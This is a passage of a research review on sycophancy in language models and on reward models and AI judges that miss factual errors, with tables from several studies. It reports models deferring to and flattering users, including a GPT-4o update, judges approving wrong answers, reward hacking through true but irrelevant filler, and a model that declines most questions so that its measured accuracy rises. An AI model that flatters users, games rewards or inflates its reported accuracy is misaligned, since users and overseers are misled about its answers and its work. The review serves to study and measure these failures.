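Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral disputes, choices between two written answers, and debate questions. On the moral disputes, the average score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Opinions expressed with more certainty usually had more effect, especially when phrased as a command such as "Consider that it's certainly A."

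Mistral's average score of 1.35 on choices between written answers depends heavily on one of its 12 values, 5.97. Without that value, the average is 0.93. With τ at one millionth, a score that close to 6 means the model practically never chose A when the user leaned against it, so the size of the score depends mostly on τ. The ratio also gives different scores to equal percentage-point drops. A drop from 10% to 1% scores 1, while a drop from 99% to 90% scores 0.04. The percentage-point effects in the crossed test are easier to compare.

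### What makes models defer?

The standard explanation for sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of that work, both people and preference models (reward models trained on human choices) rate responses higher when they affirm the user. Training a model to get high ratings would then teach it to agree with users even when they are wrong.

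An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, seemed to support this in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

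The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also worsened the sycophancy in some cases. The account gives no estimate of how much each change contributed.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. User approval was part of both the training signal and the evidence for releasing the model, so the user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

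Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found weaker support for the standard explanation in the data itself. They used an AI judge to assess responses from three collections of human choices for whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly the response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

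| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Two of the datasets fit this conclusion, but in Chatbot Arena the preference was much stronger for the invalid moral claims than for the valid factual ones. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much training would strengthen a weak preference. In a separate experiment with a small model, they found that an AI judge's grading instructions can also reward agreement.

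At least in Llama-3.1-8B, later training seems to strengthen a response to opinions that the model had already learned from text, so human ratings probably don't create the mechanism from nothing. Chen and colleagues examined the model before instruction tuning and found seven of the ten strongest opinion heads already in place. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had before tuning (0.116 against 0.051), while the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed.

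Information about the user can make an already trained model more deferential. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

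A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a profile doesn't by itself explain the increase. A long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly lowered the rate. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the total increase shrank to 2.4 points. The profile gives the model no new evidence about whether the claim is true, so most of the increase is probably oversensitivity. But none of the test messages contained a claim labelled as valid, so a model that challenged everything its users said would get a perfect score.

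### When a model stops listening

Training a model to resist its users could also make it ignore valid corrections. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. These made up half of the questions in the comparison, so the rates below combine helpful and harmful changes of answer.

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer | Difference |
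|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on an ordinary sycophancy test, but it also mostly ignored the sources that deserved more trust, and it distinguished less between them and the user. Because Opus 5 may just be surer of its first answers, the researchers also compared each model's behavior before and after they instructed it not to be too agreeable. When the instruction made a model follow the user less, it usually made the model follow credible sources less too (a correlation of 0.87 across the four commercial models).

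They found a partial explanation in two small open models. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress sycophantic answers, using −w·∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ measures how improbable such an answer is under the model. They then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, out of billions, excluding those that mattered most for other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights had no effect.

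The same change weakened useful corrections. The table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the suggested answer, in log odds.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama lost 53% of its response to the good correction but only 35% of its response to the bad suggestion, so by this measure it became less discerning. Qwen lost 25% and 42% respectively, so it became more discerning. Between 30% and 39% of the weights found to support updating from reliable sources also support sycophancy, compared with about 1% of the weights that support factual recall. The overlap is too large to be an accident but far from complete, so a more precise intervention might reduce sycophancy while preserving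 the model's response to reliable sources.

Flattery may need a separate remedy. Zeroing the weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise or emotional validation in either model, and in Qwen the average score for overly positive feedback rose from 42.2 to 47.9. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, target this social form of sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model rewrite responses to be progressively more or less sycophantic, then looked for internal features whose activation rose steadily across the rewrites. Suppressing or opposing these features reduced sycophancy more than the other methods they compared did. But their measure counts validation, indirect wording and acceptance of the user's framing, so it can't show whether the model still follows good evidence.

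Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not work reliably. In Shapira's tests, one such instruction cut Llama's rate of giving way from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.0% to 35.9%. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models "Do not be sycophantic", Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 became more inclined to disagree with the user.

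Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples that lead the model to consider what the user's remark suggests, what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and what general knowledge supports. On the debate questions, the examples brought most models' scores close to zero. For moderately confident opinions, Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07.

Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected. With the worked examples, its score was −0.374 when the user sounded certain, which means it said yes only 42% as often to users who favoured "yes" as to users who opposed it. Users' opinions still influence the answers of a model like this, but in the opposite direction.

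The researchers then ran a nearly full crossed test, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the worked examples and 100 debate questions. Each question came with a paragraph of supporting evidence, a paragraph of opposing evidence or no evidence, and a user who leaned yes or no. When the user leaned yes, the model said yes 57–59% of the time with supporting evidence, 42–43% with none and 28–32% with opposing evidence. Evidence shifted its answers in the same direction when the user leaned no, and S stayed near zero. Reversing the evidence changed the share of yes answers by roughly 28 points, while reversing the user's opinion changed it very little.

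With opposing evidence, S was slightly negative, which Bhalla and Gligorić interpret as the model updating properly on it. But both prompts behind each score contain the same evidence, so a negative score can only mean that the model leaned slightly against the user. They also ran the check only with the worked examples in place, so there is no way to tell whether the examples made the model less responsive to evidence. Debate questions have no settled answer, so nobody can say whether 28 points is the right amount.

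## Do reward models and AI judges notice factual errors?

Language models learn what to say partly from the grades other models give their answers. A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, which developers use to train a second model or to choose among its answers. An AI judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade or compare answers. If someone changes a correct date in an answer to a wrong one, the grade should drop. A grader that gives both versions the same grade is excessively invariant, and training a model on those grades does not favor the correct version.

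### From scores to answers

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people or an automatic check have picked the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a true answer scores 2.1 and a false one 2.0, the predicted probability of preferring the true one is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5%, barely above chance.

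Training adjusts the reward model's scores to lower the loss log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). Suppose that in most training pairs the better answer is also the more fluent one, and that fluency alone puts it 4 points ahead. The loss on those pairs is then about 0.02, so learning to check facts would barely reduce it, just as learning shapes would barely have reduced the loss of the digit classifier with the planted pixel.

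To train the second model, developers let it write answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They often subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal end point of such training gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its starting probability. Take a model that gives a false answer to some question 60% of the time and the true answer 40% of the time, and let β be 0.5.

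| Scores | Predicted preference for the true answer | False answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| True answer 1.7 points ahead | 85% | 5% |
| True answer 0.1 points ahead | 52.5% | 55% |
| Equal | 50% | 60% |
| False answer 1 point ahead | 27% | 92% |

With equal scores, the odds stay where they were, so training can't correct the mistake. If the false answer earns an extra point for its confident style, its weight becomes 0.6 × e² = 4.43 against 0.4 for the true answer, which works out at 92%. The second row is the awkward one. A reward model that scores the answers 2.1 and 2.0 has ranked them correctly, and would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but the false answer is still the more likely one after training. (Real training runs usually stop short of the ideal end point, so the shifts would be smaller.)

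A gap of 0.1 is more useful in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, however small its lead.

### How many errors do graders catch?

To build the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues started with 475 prompts that people had typed to chatbots. They generated some answers normally and others by instructing a model to include subtle factual errors. Two language models then independently labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed. Each item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a grader passes if it ranks the accurate one first. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

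The table compares the factuality results with two other parts of the benchmark. In one, three of the four answers break an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". In the other, three of the four stray from the question.

| Grader | Factual errors | Broken instructions | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 87.2% | 54.4% | 96.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.6% | 66.3% | 98.4% |
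| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 54.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 57.5% | 84.1% |

These graders date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best graders now. They caught factual errors less reliably than off-topic answers, and broken instructions less reliably still, even though a short program can detect those.

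The labelling method probably makes the factuality scores too high, because it favours errors that language models can recognise. If both labelling models miss an error, the answer is labelled accurate, and if only one detects it, the answer is excluded. The factuality score also combines planted errors with errors that models made unprompted, so a grader could score well mainly by catching one kind.

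RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content when responses also differ in style. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that a judge they trained to give reasons scored 87.1% on this benchmark.

In less controlled conditions, an AI judge can prefer the less accurate model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long answers. They measured precision with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. They also asked GPT-4o which answer was better.

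| Models compared | Precision, ordinary model | Precision, reasoning model | GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | 51.4% | 38.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 55.0% |

QwQ's answers contained more supported claims than its counterpart's. DeepSeek R1's answers contained fewer than its counterpart's (27.0 on average, compared with 30.7), yet GPT-4o still preferred them slightly more often than not. However, GPT-4o was prompted to judge how well the answers followed the user's instructions, so it may have noticed some of the errors and given them little weight.

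### Approving wrong answers

In RewardBench 2's factuality test, one answer is always right, which makes the grader's job easier. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had judges decide whether a single answer was correct. A stronger model wrote a program or attempted a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a weaker model judged the result. The researchers could check every verdict against hidden tests or answer grids, though mistakes on these tasks are not factual errors in the everyday sense.

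The study tested five pairs of models in four formats. The judge saw either the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence, the answer with a critic's opinion, or a full debate between author and critic. In 14 of the 20 combinations, at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong answers. The imbalance is larger than it looks, because only about 26–40% of the answers were wrong, which gave the judges more chances to reject a correct answer than to endorse a wrong one.

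The next table shows roughly what share of the wrong answers each judge approved. Each share is the published error rate divided by the fraction of answers that were wrong. The sets of questions differ slightly between formats.

| Judge (author of the answers) | Answer alone | With the author's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% | 70% | 47% |
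| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3.5-122B) | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20B (gpt-oss-120B) | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B (Qwen3.5-35B) | 32% | 38% | 43% |

With the author's defence, Claude Opus 4.5 approved 70% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, and rejected 4% of the right ones instead of 35%. The defence therefore made the judge more agreeable, much as a user's opinion does in sycophancy, but did little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic more than halved the share of wrong answers that Gemini 3 Flash approved, compared with the defence alone, but didn't help the two weakest judges.

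Elasky and colleagues also argue that rewarding a wrong answer does more damage than failing to reward a right one, because it teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

### The right choice for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better answer without noticing what is wrong with the other one. Wang and colleagues measured this with checklists. They took comparisons in which human experts had explained their preference, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate points. Each of 19 models then listed its five main reasons and chose an answer. Another model matched these reasons one to one with the experts' points, allowing partial matches. The researchers call the result rationale consistency:

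RC = the average of (matched points / all the experts' points)

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred response B because response A never mentioned the name and exceeded 100 characters. o3 checked the length and noticed the missing name. o3-mini also chose B, but because B had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled each option. All three would still be true if B's advertisements were lengthened far beyond the limit. That change would be decisive, and o3-mini might well have missed it, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

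A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a judge overlooked 60% of what mattered, because the judge may have had good reasons that the experts didn't write down, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores. A judge can rely on a shortcut without deceiving anyone, although Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment".

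Training that rewards only the right choice seems to make this worse. In experiments, rationale consistency declined during such training. Multiplying the reward for the right choice by a reward for giving the experts' reasons raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, and the resulting judge scored 3% higher on RM-Bench than one trained on choices alone.

### Missed, unknown or outweighed?

Researchers don't agree on why graders let errors through. A grader may not have learned the relevant fact, may have learned it but not use it to check the answer, or may detect the error but deduct too little for it. A reward model's scores can't distinguish these explanations, because any of them could produce a gap of 0.1 between a true and a false answer.

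Some judges plainly lack the ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, so it often had no right answer to compare with. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge of programs, its score with the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80. (The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.)

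But a simpler prompt raised the original judge's score to 0.75, more than half of the gain from using the larger model. The simpler prompt can't have given the judge any new knowledge. In one transcript, Qwen3.5-35B approved a faulty program after tracing the examples from the problem and one trivial case. When a critic pointed out that the program accepted impossible inputs, the same judge built a new test that exposed the fault, so it could do the check but hadn't done it unprompted. The evidence from prompts is a little unreliable, though, because the simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B worse, and Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* that AI judges often change their verdicts when someone rewords their instructions.

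A judge can also miss an error after being told the decisive fact. In another transcript, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1, and the critic named zero as the failing case. gpt-oss-20B replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues also had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share in which it had done its own checking was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. The judge apparently treated the critic's objection as an opinion to summarise. No human checked Claude's classifications.

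The best evidence that weighting matters in reward models comes from their training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base models on two collections of preferences. One collection made them better at spotting factual errors, and the other made them better at spotting off-topic and unsafe answers. Since the base models were the same, the difference probably lies in how much weight the reward models learned to give each kind of flaw. Skywork's small reward model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual errors, although Gemini almost certainly has more factual knowledge. But Skywork's model may have learned to recognise signs of planted errors rather than to give factual errors more weight.

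A tester could tell these explanations apart by asking one judge three questions about the same error: what the correct fact is, whether the answer contains a mistake, and what grade the answer deserves. If the judge gets the fact wrong, it lacks the knowledge. If it gets the fact right but says the answer has no mistake, it missed the error. If it identifies the mistake but still grades the answer too high, it gave the error too little weight. None of these studies asks the same judge all three questions.

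### True but beside the point

If graders overlook factual errors, developers can use a reward that checks facts directly. Chen and colleagues built one from VeriScore:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support. The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance. In the third term, w is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1.

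If an answer makes five true claims and five false ones, its first term is 5/11 = 0.45. Adding 20 true statements about something else raises that term to 25/31 = 0.81, although all five errors remain. Losing the relevance bonus would lower the score by at most 0.1.

Chen and colleagues saw this in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

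| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that general statements that were true but less relevant had inflated its scores. This is also excessive invariance, because replacing a relevant fact with an irrelevant one makes the answer worse but doesn't change the first two terms of the reward.

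Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in October 2026. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they report that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. When they asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

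Amatya and colleagues' results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that it taught the model to produce more. Filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, at the low end of the 36–46% range for models that wrote long answers. They trained for only about a tenth as many steps as Chen's original study and adjusted only a small set of added weights. That may be why the relevance term made no measurable difference in their runs, whereas it raised the win rate by 11 points in Chen's. A bonus of 0.1 can matter because the training method compares several answers to the same question, and when their precision is similar, the bonus determines which one scores highest.

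Filler also raises scores on standard measures of factual accuracy. For all the models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and by 11–15 points on a broader set of questions. Those drops are upper limits, because the automatic filter rejected too many claims as irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's rejections.

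The same check suggests that VeriScore tends to err by rejecting true claims, while most AI judges tend to err by accepting false ones. When VeriScore accepted a claim as supported, the researchers agreed 97% of the time, but they agreed with only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore treats even a true claim as false if its search finds no evidence for it, so a reward based on it can discourage a model from stating true but obscure facts.

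A score can also fail to reflect how many questions a model answers. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with probability p of being right averages 3p − 1 points for answering, so declining scores higher on average whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 factual questions, the released KnowRL model declined 93% of the time, compared with 10% before training. Its number of right answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excluded declined questions.

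### Reward errors that do no harm

Not every mistake in a reward makes the trained model worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argued in April 2026 that some mistakes have almost no effect and that others speed up learning. They analysed policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on rewards. In its simplest form, an answer's logit (its raw score) changes at the rate

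π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the model's current average reward.

An error on a very rare answer hardly matters, because π(y) is close to zero. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, a false answer that wrongly earns an extra point rises from a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. An error is also usually harmless if the reward stays below the average. When the average is 0.3, a false answer that gets 0.1 instead of 0 still becomes less likely.

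Helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose a model usually gives a vague answer to a question, often gives a false one and seldom gives the right one.

| Answer | Probability | Correct reward | Rate of change | Rate if the vague answer gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 1 | +0.035 | +0.048 |
| Vague | 50% | 0.5 | +0.100 | −0.025 |
| False | 45% | 0 | −0.135 | −0.023 |

With correct rewards, the vague answer's logit grows almost three times as fast as the right answer's because the model gives the vague answer more often. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model doesn't distinguish vague answers from false ones and gives both 0, only the right answer's logit grows. In this case, an overly invariant reward model trains the other model faster than a perfect reward model would.

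The argument doesn't apply to the confident false answer that starts at 60% and earns an extra point, because that answer is neither rare nor low-scoring. The proofs also assume a single prompt, a simplified model and exact gradients. As a practical test, Shang and colleagues designed measures of accuracy that count harmful ranking errors more heavily. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

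Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy matters more for some uses than for others. Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 closely tracked performance in best-of-16 sampling (a correlation of 0.87), and factuality correlated with that performance more strongly than the benchmark's other five parts did. When they used 17 reward models for training, those with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models. But when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different starting models, the results were much worse, even if the reward model had a high score.

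## How can such blind spots be found?

A model can have high average accuracy despite ignoring decisive features, because test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well shortcuts alone predict the labels in five public datasets for testing AI judges. Predictors that saw only the surface form of two answers reproduced 55–67% of the labels, where guessing would give about 50%. RewardBench's developers had tried to keep judges from scoring well on their dataset, one of the five, by favoring long answers. They overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of the pairs.

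Ordinary robustness tests use only neutral edits, so a model that gives the same answer to every question would pass them all. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without irrelevant text. The average similarity between the two lists was 0.80–0.86, compared with 0.57–0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The researchers acknowledge that a model producing generic lists would count as perfectly invariant. Their comparison with unrelated cases would expose a model that gave one list for everything, but it can't show whether a model notices a small change that matters.

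### A two-sided test

Chen and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers:

S = the share of neutral edits after which the output stays the same
R = the share of decisive edits after which the output changes

A model with a constant output has S = 1 and R = 0. A model that changes its output after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, and neither reads the input in any useful sense. A high S puts no limit on how low R can be, so a tester has to measure both. In practice, a two-sided test could run like this:

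1. List the features that people consider decisive for the task. For questions about a medicine, these might include the dose, the patient's age and the word "not".
2. Make two small edits to each test input, one that changes a decisive feature and one that changes something else.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the model's outputs whether each edit changes the right answer, and discard the edits that fail.
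4. Run the model, and keep the cases in which it answered the original input correctly.
5. Report how often the output stays the same after a decisive edit and how often it changes after a neutral one.

Suppose a tester makes 200 decisive edits, and the model answers 180 of the original inputs correctly. After the edit, 54 of those 180 outputs stay the same. The rate of excessive invariance is 54/180 = 30%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

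1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 180) = 0.067,

or about 7 percentage points either way. (This assumes one edit per original. Several edits to the same input tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true margin wider.) If 9 of 180 neutral edits change the output, the rate of oversensitivity is 5%.

Suppose an audit finds that 18 of the decisive edits never changed the right answer, and that the output had stayed the same in all 18. Removing them leaves 36 unchanged outputs out of 162, or 22%. This correction is larger than the margin of error, which accounts only for sampling error, not for faulty edits. A correction in this direction is to be expected, because a good model keeps its output when the right answer hasn't changed, so counting such edits as decisive overstates its blind spots.

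Chen and colleagues applied a two-sided test to seven AI judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some decisive edits widened the claim, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". A judge can seem more sensitive just because its cutoff between verdicts makes its verdict change easily, so the researchers asked for graded scores, set the cutoffs themselves, and compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90. On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed after only 31.9% of decisive ones. Extending a claim to a new subject area changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, and removing a hedge changed it 21.0% of the time. These rates include pairs where the first verdict was wrong, so they aren't directly comparable with the 30% in the example.

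### Contrast sets and directional tests

Tests of this kind became common in language research in 2020. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit examples from ten existing test sets by hand, usually to change the right answer. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took roughly a working week. The researchers then measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model got the original and every altered version right.

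Consistency falls both when a model is excessively invariant and when it makes ordinary errors. But where each original has one altered version and only two answers are plausible, the published figures can be used to estimate how often a model that got the original right gave the same answer to the altered version. The last column below shows this estimate, calculated as (original − both right) / original. It assumes that accuracy on the originals chosen for editing was the same as the published accuracy on original examples.

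| Task and model | Original | Altered | Both right | Old answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (BERT) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 17% |
| Is an argument for or against a claim? (RoBERTa) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 13% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (a parser using ELMo) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 73% |

The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard parsing test mostly attached the phrase to the same word regardless of its wording. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the altered ones, so the altered examples weren't simply harder.

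Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal a fault in a model but can't show that the model has none. A model that passes may still ignore a feature that nobody edited.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced a related method, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy* (a 2020 paper, unrelated to the medical study of the same name). In a directional test, the tester states in advance how an edit should affect the output. One test took two questions that meant the same thing and replaced "Donald Trump" with "John Green" in one of them, so that their meanings differed. BERT failed in 35.1% of these cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. But some directional tests can't detect excessive invariance, because they accept an unchanged output. For example, one added "You are lame." to messages sent to airlines and required only that the predicted sentiment not become more positive, so a model that ignored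 the insult would pass.

*MAWILE* (2026) extends the idea to AI judges. For each type of edit, this toolkit specifies the effect on the verdict and the checks that the edit must pass.

Gardner and colleagues thought decisive edits were very hard to automate, because a program that writes them usually has to be able to do the task already. The pipeline in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses language models anyway. By default, Claude Opus 4.5 writes edits meant to change an answer, edits meant to leave it alone and borderline edits, while Claude Haiku 4.5 serves as the oracle that labels them. Opus is instructed to write edits whose effect another model will predict wrongly, since obvious edits reveal little. This makes the decisive edits less reliable, because a correct prediction looks wrong when the oracle mislabels an edit, so the search for surprising edits also favours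 mislabelled ones.

### Taking the input away

Removing an input altogether is easier than editing it, and the mirage score does this with pictures. As the chest X-ray questions showed, a model can do well without the picture because the answers can be worked out from the questions. A drop in performance can mislead too, because it can show that a model needs something in the input, but not which part. The classifier that relied on a planted pixel would drop to guessing if it got blank images, even though it never used the digit.

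### Measuring how far a score moves

Tests that count changed answers miss smaller reactions, such as a drop in confidence. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measured such reactions in nine encoders that give a similarity score s(I, c) to an image I and a caption c. For 40,000 photographs with five human captions each, a program wrote paraphrases c′, such as "a photo of…", and contradictory captions c†, in which it swapped one object, colour or number for another. Three measures summarise the results:

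invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|
sensitivity gap = average of [s(I, c) − s(I, c†)]
positive rate = share of contradictory captions with s(I, c) > s(I, c†)

For one photograph, the encoder EVA02-CLIP gave the caption "A cat sitting on top of a bike" a score of 0.301. Replacing "cat" with "person" lowered the score to 0.210. The same change raised SigLIP's score from −0.079 to −0.007, even though it made the caption false.

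| Encoder | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 89.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |
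| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

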